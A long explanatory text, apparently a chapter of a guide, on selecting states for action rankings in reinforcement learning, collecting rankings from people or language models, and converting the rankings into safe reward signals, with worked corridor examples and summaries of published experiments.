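A teacher that has mastered the task can supply the values, but they may not suit the student. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) points out that the teacher's values are correct only if the student keeps following the teacher's policy. In the corridor, the spreads in A, B and C are 0.081, 0.171 and 0.19 for a student that acts optimally afterwards, and about 0.086, 0.276 and 0.528 for one that moves at random. A threshold of 0.2 selects no cells for the optimal student, and B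 and C for the random one.

These rules also pick redundant states. In the grid world with water, Brown and colleagues found that the critical-states rule picked many cells that mattered for the same reason. The rule also needed careful tuning of t.

The designer can calculate **policy entropy** without knowing any optimal values. An agent that goes left or right in B with equal probability has an entropy of 0.693 there. If it goes left 99% of the time, its entropy is 0.056, so a rule that picks high-entropy states skips B even though the agent is almost always wrong there. The rule also selects states with two equally good actions, where the agent has no reason to settle on either.

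**Disagreement.** This rule avoids wasting questions on such ties. Suppose four reward models each predict whether the ranker will put right above left. If two are certain of yes and two are certain of no, the answer will rule out half of them, and the formula gives a gain of one bit. If all four put the probability at 50%, the gain is 0. But models that have learned from the same data may share an error and so agree on the wrong answer.

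The rule can also select questions that people can't answer. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clip in which a robot arm barely moves. The models may be uncertain about it, but a person has nothing to judge. *SENIOR* instead selects pairs of clips in which the arm moves a lot and in different directions. The full method combines this selection rule with a change to how the agent explores. On six simulated tasks, with a program instead of people supplying the preferences, it raised an existing algorithm's average success rate from 54% to 97%.

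**Visit frequency.** Counting visits is easy and covers one of the two factors in the identity. But it ignores how bad a mistake would be, so it would put the slow passage ahead of the staircase. It also misses narrow connections between parts of a task, such as a doorway that the agent has rarely got through but must use to reach the goal.

The designer can treat the choice of states as a set cover problem, listing the inequalities that all the possible rankings would produce and looking for the fewest states that imply the whole list. In the corridor, any one cell is enough. The usual method is greedy, adding at each step whichever state covers the most inequalities still missing. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies this to demonstrations and gives a guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. In the general theory, this means that for a fixed number of picks, the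 greedy method covers at least 63% as much as the best possible picks would, but it may need considerably more than the minimum number to cover everything.

In random grid worlds, Brown and colleagues found that tests built with set cover were almost always right and needed fewer questions than tests built from critical states. But the designer must already have the optimal policy and the features. The method also doesn't account for the size of each loss, so an inequality with a loss of 0.01 counts as much as one with a loss of 1,000.

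### What experiments with small budgets found

The early experiments used a program as the teacher. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) let one agent suggest actions to another a limited number of times, called the advice budget. They tested several ways of using it in Pac-Man and in Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the teacher gave it.

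In one of their methods, importance advising, the teacher gives advice whenever the spread of its action values exceeds t, until the budget runs out. Another, mistake correcting, adds the condition that the student is about to choose wrongly. This is close to what the identity implies, since a state where the student already chooses well adds nothing to the loss. However, the student has to announce each action in advance, and Fachantidis and colleagues note that nobody could expect this of a person playing a fast game.

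Torrey and Taylor's teacher recommended a single action and already knew the task. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, removed the expert teacher. They started with a record of an agent's moves that contained no rewards, and revealed the true reward in a limited share of the states. An algorithm then filled in 0 or the lowest possible reward everywhere else and learned a policy from the result. They tested this on six small tasks and four simplified Atari games. For four of the small tasks, these are the average returns with rewards in half of the states:

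| Task | States common in the original record | States common under the latest policy | States at random | Best possible selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 7.2 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Tree | 15.4 | 16.4 | 13.2 | about 17.8 |
| CliffWalk | −165.9 | −86.7 | −1,235.8 | about −75 |
| TwoRooms | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

No selection rule was best in every environment. Random selection did very badly in CliffWalk, where the agent has to avoid a drop, but was easily the best in TwoRooms, where success depends on a passage that the original agent seldom used. Chaudhari and colleagues also tried a guided rule that starts with frequently visited states and gradually shifts towards those leading to the highest estimated value. It generally did well with large budgets, once the estimates had improved, but in TwoRooms it did no better than selecting states by visit count.

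The figures for smaller budgets show how little feedback can be enough in principle. With rewards in the best 10% of states, the agent would have earned about 17 in Tree and 1.0 in TwoRooms, nearly the maximum in each. With the same budget, the rules in the study reached at most 8.0 and 0.3. They therefore fell short more because of which states they chose than because they had too little feedback.

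Trying every possible set is impractical even for small tasks, as there are about 126 trillion ways to choose 25 states out of 50. Adding one state at a time, always the one that improves the policy most, came close to the best result and takes at most 1,250 trials for a task of that size. But each trial requires measuring how well the resulting policy performs under the true reward. The best sets shared some features that a designer could look for without running trials. They included states along the best routes and, in tasks involving chance, states from which the agent could get back to those routes. They also included traps and other penalty states, even when very few states could be ranked.

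These results are for reward labels, not action rankings, and the algorithm treated missing rewards as 0 or lower. A designer with a sound task reward would probably need less feedback, because the agent could still learn in the states without rankings.

Wang and colleagues provide evidence from much larger systems, although their experiment had no ranker. They trained language models on mathematics problems and had a program check each final answer. Normally, every token in an answer contributes to the update of the model. In the comparison runs, they used only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. These are the average scores on six sets of mathematics problems:

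| Model | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 66.6 | 70.7 |

Using only the other 80% of tokens made the smallest model much worse. On the two larger models, using 10% instead of 20% reduced performance slightly. The method also performed better on a Llama model, but the scores were so low that Wang and colleagues considered the result less convincing.

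The experiment supports the idea that a minority of states drives learning. It doesn't show that a ranker could ignore the other 80% of states, because the selected tokens got their reward from a program that checked every answer in full.

Later work has mostly moved away from a fixed cut-off. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that many high-entropy tokens share a word stem with tokens of very low entropy, so a cut-off discards tokens that also matter for reasoning. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the high-entropy minority matters because, where entropy is low, the outcome of an answer can shift the probabilities only slightly on average. It still recommends giving low-entropy tokens less weight rather than none. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) selects tokens by how widely the model spreads its attention over the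 earlier text. Training on those tokens alone sometimes failed because the answers became too short or the reasoning became unstable. If these findings carry over to rankings, a designer should concentrate on the uncertain states but still sample some of the others.

### When a few rankings are too few

**Without a task reward,** the rankings have to generalize to unranked states through features. If the features are poor, Zhang and colleagues' worst case applies, and the ranker may have to rank actions in every state.

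**The agent hasn't yet visited a state it can't recover from.** Suppose the robot has never been near the staircase, so its visit count there is 0. Several reward models may make the same wrong prediction because none was trained on a fall. Waiting for the agent to find the state is dangerous and slow. Zhang and colleagues showed that the time needed to teach a student in hard-to-reach states can grow by a factor of (1 ÷ ((1 − ε)p))^D, where ε is the probability of a random exploratory move, p is the smallest probability of any possible transition, and D is the number of steps to the most remote state. With ε at 0.1, p at 0.5 and D at 20, the factor is over 8 million.

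A ranker with a floor plan or a simulator can rank the actions at the staircase before the robot gets there, but only if someone thinks to include that state. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) describes a check that could help people notice such states. The system shows the user the states where its policy treats the choice of action as critical. If the user thinks another state is critical but the policy doesn't treat it that way, the user should take control there. That state is also an obvious candidate for a ranking.

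**Training can make a rare state common.** The identity uses visit counts under the current policy, so correcting the policy in one state can completely change another state's share of the loss.

**Example – A correction that moves the whole loss**

An agent starts in A, where it goes left 99% of the time, and it always goes left in B. It never reaches G, so it loses the full 0.81. Only 0.015 of this loss comes from B, because the agent is rarely there.

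After the designer ranks the actions in A, the agent always goes right from that cell. It moves back and forth between A and B forever and still loses 0.81, but the entire loss now comes from B.

The CliffWalk results suggest that this also happens beyond such a small example. With rewards in 30% of the states, choosing states common in the original record gave an average return of −462.5, while choosing them one at a time, according to where the latest policy went, gave −93.0. A designer should therefore save part of the ranking budget until training has changed the agent's behaviour, and then choose more states.

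## Collecting the rankings: what to ask, whom to ask and what goes wrong

Once the designer has chosen the states, they must decide what to ask the ranker. Rankers can understand the obvious question, "Which action is better here?", in at least three ways.

### Three readings of one question

Suppose cell B in the corridor also has a side door. Leaving through it earns 0.5 immediately and ends the episode. The agent is untrained, so it goes left or right with equal probability and never tries the door.

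| Reading | Right | Left | Door | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which action earns more on this move? | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Door, then right and left tied |
| Which is better if the agent acts optimally afterwards? | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.5 | Right, left, door |
| Which is better if the agent carries on as it does now? | 0.662 | 0.386 | 0.5 | Right, door, left |

If the designer asked three rankers, one for each reading, and took a majority vote on every pair, the combined ranking would be right, door, left. That ranks the door, worth 0.5, above a step left, worth 0.729, for an agent that acts optimally.

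Asking about the immediate reward adds nothing if the task reward is sound, because the task reward already provides it. The inequalities on Q* in the earlier sections assume optimal behaviour after the ranked action, so a designer who relies on them should state that assumption in the question: "Suppose the robot makes no mistakes after this move. Which move should it make now?" People who have just watched the agent find it easier to judge actions by its present behaviour, but their answers go out of date as it learns. For example, ranking the door above left is correct only until the agent stops wandering and learns the way.

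### Feedback that shifts as the agent improves

People don't always give feedback the meaning the designer intends. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green cells. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise), but the dog followed a fixed programme regardless of their ratings. In the first two episodes it behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third, every dog took the same acceptable route, which avoided the green cells but wasn't the shortest.

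People whose dog had been bad gave the first step of the third episode a mean score of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from those whose dog had been acceptable and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. Individual scores varied widely, and only the first group differed reliably from the other two. On average, though, people rewarded the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and punished the same step when it didn't.

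The side door gives a similar pattern. Suppose the agent goes right in A and C but left in B. It shuttles between A and B and earns nothing, so B has a value of 0 and the door has an advantage of +0.5. Once the agent goes right in B as well, the value of B is 0.9 and the door's advantage is −0.4. A teacher whose feedback matched the advantage would first praise the agent for using the door and later punish it for doing so.

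MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH on this idea. It treats each piece of feedback as the advantage of the action under the current policy and adjusts the policy directly. They showed that it converges to a local optimum if the feedback equals the advantage. One team member used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER, an older method that assumes feedback doesn't depend on the current policy, learned only the three simplest behaviours and tended to forget what it had learned earlier.

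Rankings avoid part of this problem, because much of the shift in praise comes from the state value, which doesn't affect the order of the actions. In the example, going right stays first, but going left moves from last place to second because it is worth 0 while the agent shuttles and 0.729 afterwards. The designer should therefore record which version of the policy the ranker had seen. It is unclear how often real rankers would reorder actions this way, because the dog experiment collected praise and punishment rather than rankings.

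People also appear to look beyond the immediate reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared two explanations of how people choose between short segments of behaviour. One is based on each segment's total reward, and the other on its regret, which is the sum of how far each action falls short of the best one under the optimal policy. Regret explained the choices better. The two measures can differ even in simple cases. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes two segments that both have a total reward of −2, but most people would probably reject the one with a regret of 4. Neither explanation involves the agent's current policy, so this comparison can't show whether people had optimal or typical behaviour in mind.

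### Goals mixed with beliefs

To look ahead, a ranker has to imagine what will happen next, and may imagine it wrongly.

**Example – A passage that doesn't exist**

The ranker believes that a passage leads from the left wall of A straight to G. Going left in A would then be worth 1 and going right 0.81, so the ranker ranks left first.

The training program models the wall as solid and interprets the ranking as if the ranker knew this too. Under that assumption, a preference for the agent hitting the wall can explain the ranking. A hidden reward of just over 0.081 per bump is enough, and the best policy under that reward is to stay in A and hit the wall forever.

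Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, analyse this confusion of goals with beliefs. They propose that people choose between two short runs by adding the reward in each run to their own estimate of what will follow:

score = total reward in the run + V(last state)

Here V is the person's estimate, which may be wrong. The program fits the rewards and the estimates separately, so it can attribute the ranker's choice in A to a high estimate for hitting the wall rather than to a reward for doing so. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the fitted reward then matches the person's goals even if the beliefs are false. They mainly assume that some reward function can express those goals and that the person prefers the run they expect to lead to the better future.

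They tested this with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One of them believed the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The program recovered the same reward from either person's choices. But it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is more than a supervisor with time for fifty junctions can supply.

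Learning was faster when both runs ended in the same state, because the estimate of the future then cancels out. Action rankings seldom benefit from this, since two actions in one state usually lead to different places. An exception would be two moves that both lead from B to C, one across the flower bed and one around it. In other states, the designer can at least show the ranker where each action leads, using a floor plan or a short simulation.

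### Pairs, partial rankings and full rankings

The next decision is how much of the ranking to ask for. If the ranker compares two actions at a time, the formats require these numbers of comparisons:

| Format | 4 actions | 20 actions |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 1 | 1 |
| Best action only | 3 | 19 |
| Best two, in order | up to 4 | up to 23 |
| Full ranking by sorting | up to 5 | up to 69 |
| Every pair | 6 | 190 |

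Sorting needs fewer comparisons than judging every pair because it places each new action by comparing it with the middle action in the list so far, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. It assumes the ranker is consistent, so it skips comparisons that could reveal a contradiction.

Most people could write down the order of four actions. With 20, a sensible compromise is to ask for the best three in order and leave the rest tied. This gives an order for 54 of the 190 pairs, including every pair that involves the best action.

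Larger groups can also work better than pairs. In *Promptable Behaviors* (2023), users compared groups of trajectories instead of individual ones, and this was 17.8% more effective in a human evaluation. It is unclear whether comparing groups of actions would bring a similar gain.

The form should offer "equal" and "cannot tell" as separate answers. When a ranker marks two actions as equal, the program can give them similar scores. "Cannot tell" means only that the ranker doesn't know, so the program should leave that pair out, and the designer can send it to someone who knows more. If the form offers neither answer, a ranker who doesn't know has to guess, and nobody can later distinguish the guess from a considered answer.

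A continuous action, such as a steering angle, has too many options to list, so the ranker orders a few candidates. Suppose the angle can be anything from −40 to 40 degrees, and the ranker puts 8 degrees first out of −24, −8, 8 and 24. If the action's value rises to a single peak and then falls as the angle increases, the best angle lies between −8 and 24. Ranking four more evenly spaced candidates inside that range narrows it to a range about 13 degrees wide. With a pillar straight ahead, however, there are two peaks, one for steering to each side, and this search may settle on the worse one.

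### Ranking compared with rating

The ranker could instead rate each action separately, for example as bad, fair or good. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has the best human data on this choice. Twenty people each spent 30 minutes rating one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot as good or bad, and another 30 minutes choosing the better of two clips.

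The participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. They said in a survey that they found comparing more demanding and more frustrating, although they liked the two methods equally. The agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. But each comparison requires watching two clips, so people watched more clips per minute when comparing (17.4 against 14). Someone who ranks actions looks at a single scene however many actions there are, so ratings probably save less time over ranking actions than over comparing clips.

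Rating scales well. A ranker who sorts 20 actions into five classes of four orders 160 of the 190 pairs with 20 judgements. Ranking the four actions in the top class takes at most five more comparisons. Too many classes can be a problem, though. When one of White's team rated clips using between two and eight classes, the agents did best with three to seven.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* combines the two forms of feedback. People give ratings, but its method, R4, uses only their order. It takes one run from each class and adjusts the reward until the order of the predicted returns matches the order of the classes. Eight people tested it, each rating 100 clips for one or both of two simulated robots. They chose how many classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Some put only one clip in a class. R4 nevertheless trained better agents than the method of White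 and colleagues on both robots. The participants rated their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but nobody in the study gave rankings, so it has no workload figure for ranking to compare this with.

A rating depends on the ranker's standard, and the dog experiment suggests that this standard changes as the agent improves. Such changes affect rankings less. But a ranking of four dangerous steering angles still puts one first, and only a rating can show that all four are bad. The designer can get both kinds of information by asking for a ranking and then asking which actions are acceptable.

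### A language model as the ranker

In *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2025) had one language model rank actions for another. Their agent answers questions by searching a collection of documents. The state is the question plus all earlier queries and the documents they returned. Each action is either another query or a final answer.

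They collected the rankings in four steps:

- They ran untrained agents on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and on 1,000 medical exam questions from MedQA.
- They kept only the runs that ended with the correct answer.
- In each state along those runs, they sampled several possible next actions from the agent, since there are far too many possible queries to list.
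- They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rank these actions.

The prompt set out three criteria for the ranking. Answering should rank first if, and only if, the documents already contain the answer. Queries should be precise and relevant, with basic questions before narrow ones. Queries that repeat earlier ones should rank lower. The prompt also told GPT-4o to rank the actions as if the agent had no knowledge of the subject. Without this instruction, GPT-4o might draw on its own knowledge of the answer and rank a lucky guess above a search.

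Xiong and colleagues turned the rankings into pairs of a better and a worse action and used them to train agents based on Llama-3.1-8B in three ways: imitation of the better action, direct preference optimization (DPO) on the pairs, and reinforcement learning from a reward model fitted to the pairs. Imitation was enough for agents that answer in one pass. Agents that search repeatedly gained more from the other two methods, which also use the rejected actions. DPO raised the team's own agent's score for word overlap with the correct answers by an average of 3.92%.

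A reward model can also act as a critic while the agent runs, choosing the best of ten possible actions at each step. Xiong and colleagues trained critics on different sources of feedback and tested the agents on 2WikiMultihopQA, a question set not used in training. Agents scored 57.9 with a critic trained on GPT-4o's rankings and 55.6 with one trained only on whether the final answer was correct. They scored 49.6 with a third critic, which judged each step by completing the run from there and checking the answer, apparently because it rewarded poor searches that happened to end in a correct guess. A critic trained on Llama's runs also raised the accuracy of a different model, GPT-4o-mini, on MedQA from 76.8% to 78.1%.

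The complete system, with both DPO and a critic, matched or beat agents trained only on final answers. Its advantage was clearest on questions unlike those in training.

Medically trained members of the team ranked the actions in some of the MedQA runs. The paper reports 85.8% agreement with their rankings, but describes this in one place as the agreement of GPT-4o's rankings and in another as that of the reward models trained on GPT-4o's rankings. It doesn't give the number of runs the experts ranked. It is also hard to judge whether 85.8% is high without knowing how often two experts agree.

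The method had other limits on the medical questions. With 250 training samples, the critic made the agent worse than it was without training, and the best result took 1,000. Raising the number of candidates per step from 15 to 20 reduced accuracy from 72.8% to 71.2%. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a larger set is more likely to contain a bad action that the critic scores highly. Keeping only successful runs probably makes this worse, because the critic is then trained on few of the states that follow a bad search. The gains may also come as much from GPT-4o being a stronger model than the agent as from the rankings.

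### Errors that repetition cures, and errors it doesn't

A ranker who knows that moving right is better may still click on left by mistake. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a method that assumes every answer has the same fixed probability of being correct. If that probability is 80% and mistakes are independent, the majority of three answers is correct 89.6% of the time, and the majority of five is correct 94.2% of the time.

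Repeating a question and taking the majority answer reduces random errors, as long as rankers choose the better action more than half the time. If they are right only 40% of the time, the majority of five answers is right only 31.7% of the time. The answers also have to be independent. People remember what they said before, and a language model set to give its most probable output may simply repeat itself. Asking different people or changing the order of the options helps.

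Slips are more likely when two actions are almost equally good. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, use a standard formula for this:

probability of choosing the better option = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β · difference in value))

A higher β means a more reliable ranker. When β is 10 and the ranker judges actions by Q*, it ranks right above left with probability 69% in A, 85% in B and 87% in C. Errors are most common in A, where a wrong step reduces the return least.

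This pattern also makes some errors useful. A perfect ranker always puts right first in B, so repeated answers never indicate how much better it is. If a ranker with a β of 10 puts right first 85% of the time, the formula gives a difference of about 0.17, which is the action gap. Barnett and colleagues found that asking a less reliable teacher can be more informative, but they assumed that the designer knows each teacher's β. If the true β is 20 and the designer assumes 10, the estimated gap is twice as large as it should be.

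Mistakes can also produce cycles. A ranker who compares right, wait and left in pairs, and gets 20% of comparisons wrong, has a 16% chance of producing a cycle. Using the majority of five answers for each pair reduces this to about 5%. But if the ranker judged one pair by speed, another by battery use and the third by noise, repeating the questions will produce the same cycle, and asking for a full ranking will hide it. In that case, the designer has to say which criterion comes first.

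Collecting more votes does not correct a bias that all the rankers share. Suppose they all use the same floor plan, and it is wrong at 10% of the junctions in a way that makes a wrong turn look right. However many of them vote, the share of correct answers stays below 90%. Their agreement may even persuade the designer that the answers are reliable. Correcting the bias requires a different source of information, such as trying both actions in a simulator or, as Xiong and colleagues did, having experts check a sample.

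When rankers disagree, the designer first needs to find out why. Clearer wording should help if they read the question differently, and a better floor plan should help if they have different beliefs about the building. If they want different things, collecting more answers will only give a more precise estimate of the split. Majority voting can also produce a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. If three people rank the actions right-wait-left, wait-left-right and left-right-wait, then right beats wait, wait beats left, and left beats right, each by two votes to one.

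**Example – A disagreement that looks like indifference**

Ten people rank the shortcut across the flower bed against the longer way round. Six don't care about flowers and rank the shortcut first, while the four who care a great deal rank it last.

With β at 10, a program that treats the four as mistakes estimates that everyone slightly prefers the shortcut, by about 0.04, although none of the four has that preference.

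To prevent this, the designer should record who gave each ranking and compare the rankers' answers before combining them, and then someone has to decide whether the flowers matter.

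## Turning rankings into scores and scores into rewards

Suppose the ranker puts right above wait and wait above left in cell B. A training program can't add this order to a reward directly, so it usually fits a score to each action, with higher-ranked actions scoring higher, and then converts the scores into rewards. The fitting is standard statistics, but the conversion is riskier because a poor conversion method can make the agent avoid the goal even if every ranking is correct.

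### Fitting the scores

For pairs of actions, designers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each action a in state s a score u(s, a), and assumes that the ranker puts a above b with this probability:

e^u(s, a) ÷ (e^u(s, a) + e^u(s, b))

This is the earlier formula for rankers who make more mistakes when two actions are close in value, with u equal to β times the value. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe how to fit the same kind of model to choices between runs. The score of a run is the sum of its rewards, and the program looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. With action rankings, it looks instead for the action scores that make the recorded rankings most probable. It can store these scores in a table or use a neural network, which also produces scores for states where nobody ranked the actions.

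The Plackett–Luce model extends this to longer rankings. It assumes that the ranker picks the best action from the full list, then the best of those left, and so on, and that the probability of each pick is proportional to e^u. If right, wait and left have scores of 1, 0 and −1, the ranker picks right first with probability 0.665, and then picks wait over left with probability 0.731. The full order therefore has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. (Treating the ranking as three independent pairs would give 0.471, because independent answers can also form a cycle.)

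For a partial ranking, the formula has one factor for each pick the ranker made. If the ranker orders the best three of 20 actions, there are three factors, and the other 17 actions appear only as options the ranker passed over.

The fitted scores depend on how often rankers agree. If 17 of 20 rankings in B put right above left, the most probable difference in score is ln(17 ÷ 3), or about 1.73. If all 20 agree, there is no most probable difference, because a larger one always fits slightly better. Programs prevent this by penalising large scores. Suppose there is only one ranking, right above left, and the program subtracts λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores from the logarithm of the probability. The difference is then 2.13 if λ is 0.1 and 0.67 if λ is 1. With so few rankings, the size of a score depends mostly on the designer's choice of λ and little on the action gap, which is 0.171.

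### One free constant in every state

Adding 5 to all three scores multiplies every e^u by the same number, which cancels out. Scores of 6, 5 and 4 therefore also give the ranking a probability of 0.486. Since the ranker compares actions only within a state, the designer could add a different constant in each state without changing how well the scores fit. More rankings of the same kind would not determine these constants.

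Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analysed the same problem for other kinds of feedback, including demonstrations and trajectory comparisons. Several reward functions can fit even unlimited data equally well, so Skalse and colleagues examined, for each kind of data, whether the differences between those functions affect each later use of the reward. The constants affect an agent that collects the scores as rewards, but not one that simply takes the top-scored action.

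**Example – The same rankings with opposite results**

The ranker correctly puts right above left in all three cells. The program scores right as 0.5 and left as −0.5, and uses these scores as the only reward. From B, going to the goal earns 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, while shuttling between B and C forever earns about 0.26.

The designer then adds 5 to every score. Going to the goal now earns 10.45 and shuttling earns about 50.3, so the best policy never enters G.

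There are four main ways to obtain a reward, and they treat the constants differently:

| Conversion | Reward for action a in state s | States that need rankings | Effect of the free constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw bonus | b if a is ranked first, otherwise 0 | Any | The designer fixes them by choosing 0 for the worse actions, which can create loops |
| Normalised penalty | u(s, a) − max u(s, ·) | Any | None |
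| Inverse Bellman reward | u(s, a) − γ · E[max u(s′, ·)] | All, if there is no task reward | They change the rewards but not the best policy |
| Linear programme | Whatever makes the action gap largest | All | None, because it doesn't use scores |

### Paying a bonus for the best action

The earlier example with a bonus of 0.3 for going right in B showed that a correct ranking can produce a harmful reward. A bonus b is harmful when it makes shuttling between B and C better than going to the goal. Starting in B, an agent that goes to the goal earns b + 0.9. An agent that shuttles collects b on every second move, for a total of b ÷ 0.19, which is larger once b exceeds 0.211. At b = 0.3, turning back in C is worth 1.42 and entering G is worth 1.

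For other discount factors, the limit is (1 − γ²) ÷ γ times the reward at G. If γ is 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.02 times that reward, and without discounting, any bonus is too large. Raising γ to make the agent more patient can therefore make a safe bonus harmful.

Raw bonuses have nevertheless worked in practice. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) had a person label an agent's actions and states in two Atari games as good or bad. It trained neural networks on the labels and gave the agent a bonus of 0.2 for taking the action the networks predicted was best, and 0.1 for entering a state they predicted was good. If the networks' predictions differed too much, the agent got no bonus.

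In Bowling, the agent scored 187 on average, 21.4% more than a human expert. Double DQN, a standard algorithm that uses no human feedback, scored 70.5. In Skiing, the agent did as well as the expert. Labels on actions alone were almost enough in Bowling, but labels on states alone were not.

However, Xiao and colleagues noted that the agent could start looping early in training, before the person had given enough varied feedback. They added a penalty for successive states that were nearly the same. This penalizes an agent that stays in one place, but it would miss the shuttle between B and C, where the cell changes on every move. They suggested potential-based shaping, which rules out such loops, as future work.

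A bonus for a worse action can do harm even without a loop. In *HARNESSMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) trained a controller that chooses the next operation for a language-model agent, such as retrieving a document, checking a draft or submitting it. They used a task with a single decision to prove that a bonus can change the best policy. Submitting earns 1 and checking earns 0, so a bonus above 1 for checking makes checking the better choice.

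Yi and Song concluded that rewarding checks or revisions can encourage unnecessary ones, so they trained the controller only on the quality of the finished work. Under their own scoring, this raised quality by 18.2 percentage points on an adapted set of retail tasks. In their proof, the bonus has to exceed the whole difference between the two actions. The bonus in B is for the correct action, but it does harm at only 0.211 because the agent can collect it repeatedly.

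### Penalising the other actions

The designer can avoid the loop by shifting the scores in each state so that the top action has a score of 0 and the others have negative scores. In B, the agent then gets a reward of 0 for going right and −0.3 for going left, instead of 0.3 and 0. It gains nothing by returning to B, so shuttling is worth 0 and going to the goal is still worth 0.9.

This works for any task. Suppose the extra reward F(s, a) is never positive, and is 0 for every action that is optimal under the task reward. The set of optimal policies then stays the same:

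- F can't increase the return of any policy, so no policy can earn more than V* after the designer adds it.
- An optimal policy takes only optimal actions, so it never incurs a penalty. It still earns V* and remains optimal.
- Any other policy earns less than V* from at least one state under the task reward. F can only lower that return, so the policy doesn't become optimal.

The proof sets no limit on the size of the penalties, so the designer doesn't need to know the action gap. F can be 0 in every unranked state, which helps when the designer can rank actions in only a few states. As long as the top-ranked action is right, the order of the others affects only how fast the agent learns.

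If two actions are equally good and the ranker puts one of them first, the agent receives a penalty for taking the other. Some of the original optimal policies then stop being optimal, but a policy that always takes the top-ranked action remains optimal, and no suboptimal policy becomes optimal.

The guarantee depends on the ranker putting an optimal action first.

**Example – A wrong ranking in B**

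The ranker puts left above right in B, and the program adds a penalty of p for going right. From B, going to the goal is now worth 0.9 − p, while never finishing is worth 0. If p is greater than 0.9, an agent that starts in A or B never enters G.

A smaller penalty does no harm here because there is no other way to the goal. If B had the side door worth 0.5, a penalty above 0.4 would make the agent leave through the door.

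If the ranker made the same mistake in all three cells, the agent would receive the penalty three times on its way from A. Going to the goal would be worth 0.81 − 2.71p, so a penalty of 0.3 would be enough to stop the agent from going there.

Fitted scores easily reach this size. The single ranking from the fitting example gave a difference of 2.13 or 0.67, depending on λ. If that ranking were wrong, the larger difference would keep the agent from the goal, but the smaller one would not. Capping the penalties is therefore sensible, even though the proof doesn't require it. A low cap may slow learning if the rankings are correct, but it limits the damage if some are wrong.

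The proof doesn't cover corrections to a flawed task reward, such as the penalty on the shortcut across the flower bed, because these corrections penalise an action that is optimal under that reward.

### Working backwards from scores to a reward

Designers can also treat the scores as if they were the optimal action values and work out which reward would produce them. The Bellman equation links the two:

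Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max Q*(s′, ·)]

Here E is the average over possible next states s′, and max takes the highest action value in that state, or 0 if the episode has ended. Replacing Q* with the scores u and rearranging gives the inverse Bellman reward:

r(s, a) = u(s, a) − γ · E[max u(s′, ·)]

Under this reward, the scores satisfy the Bellman equation. In a finite task with γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the scores are the optimal action values and the best policy takes the top-scored action in every state.

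The free constants no longer affect the policy. The table shows the reward for each move in the corridor if right has a score of 1 and left a score of 0 in every cell, and what happens after adding 5 to both scores in B:

| Move | Original reward | Reward after adding 5 in B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in A | 0.1 | −4.4 |
| Left in A | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Right in B | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| Left in B | −0.9 | 4.1 |
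| Right in C | 1 | 1 |
| Left in C | −0.9 | −5.4 |

With the original rewards, an agent in B earns 1 by going to the goal and −3.74 by shuttling between B and C. With the new rewards, it earns 6 and 1.26. Both totals rise by 5, so the goal remains better by 4.74. Moves out of B now earn 5 more, but moves into B earn 4.5 less, which is 5 discounted by one step. In general, adding a constant c(s) in each state changes the return of every policy from state s by c(s), so the order of the policies stays the same.

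This conversion is closely related to the penalties. We can split the reward into two parts:

r(s, a) = [u(s, a) − max u(s, ·)] + [max u(s, ·) − γ · E[max u(s′, ·)]]

The first bracket contains the normalised score, and the second is a potential-based shaping reward. The two conversions therefore lead to the same optimal policies but can differ in how fast the agent learns. If the scores were exactly Q*, the inverse Bellman reward would be the original task reward, so the agent would have to find the goal without help even though the ranker had supplied perfect information. The normalised scores would instead penalise each step to the left immediately.

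The program doesn't need a model of where each action leads, because it can use the state that the agent actually reaches in place of the average. But without a task reward, it needs good scores in every state that matters, and a mistake is more serious than with penalties. If left has even a slightly higher score than right in B, the agent goes left there and never reaches the goal from A or B, because no reward for entering G outweighs the mistake.

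### Making the action gap as large as possible

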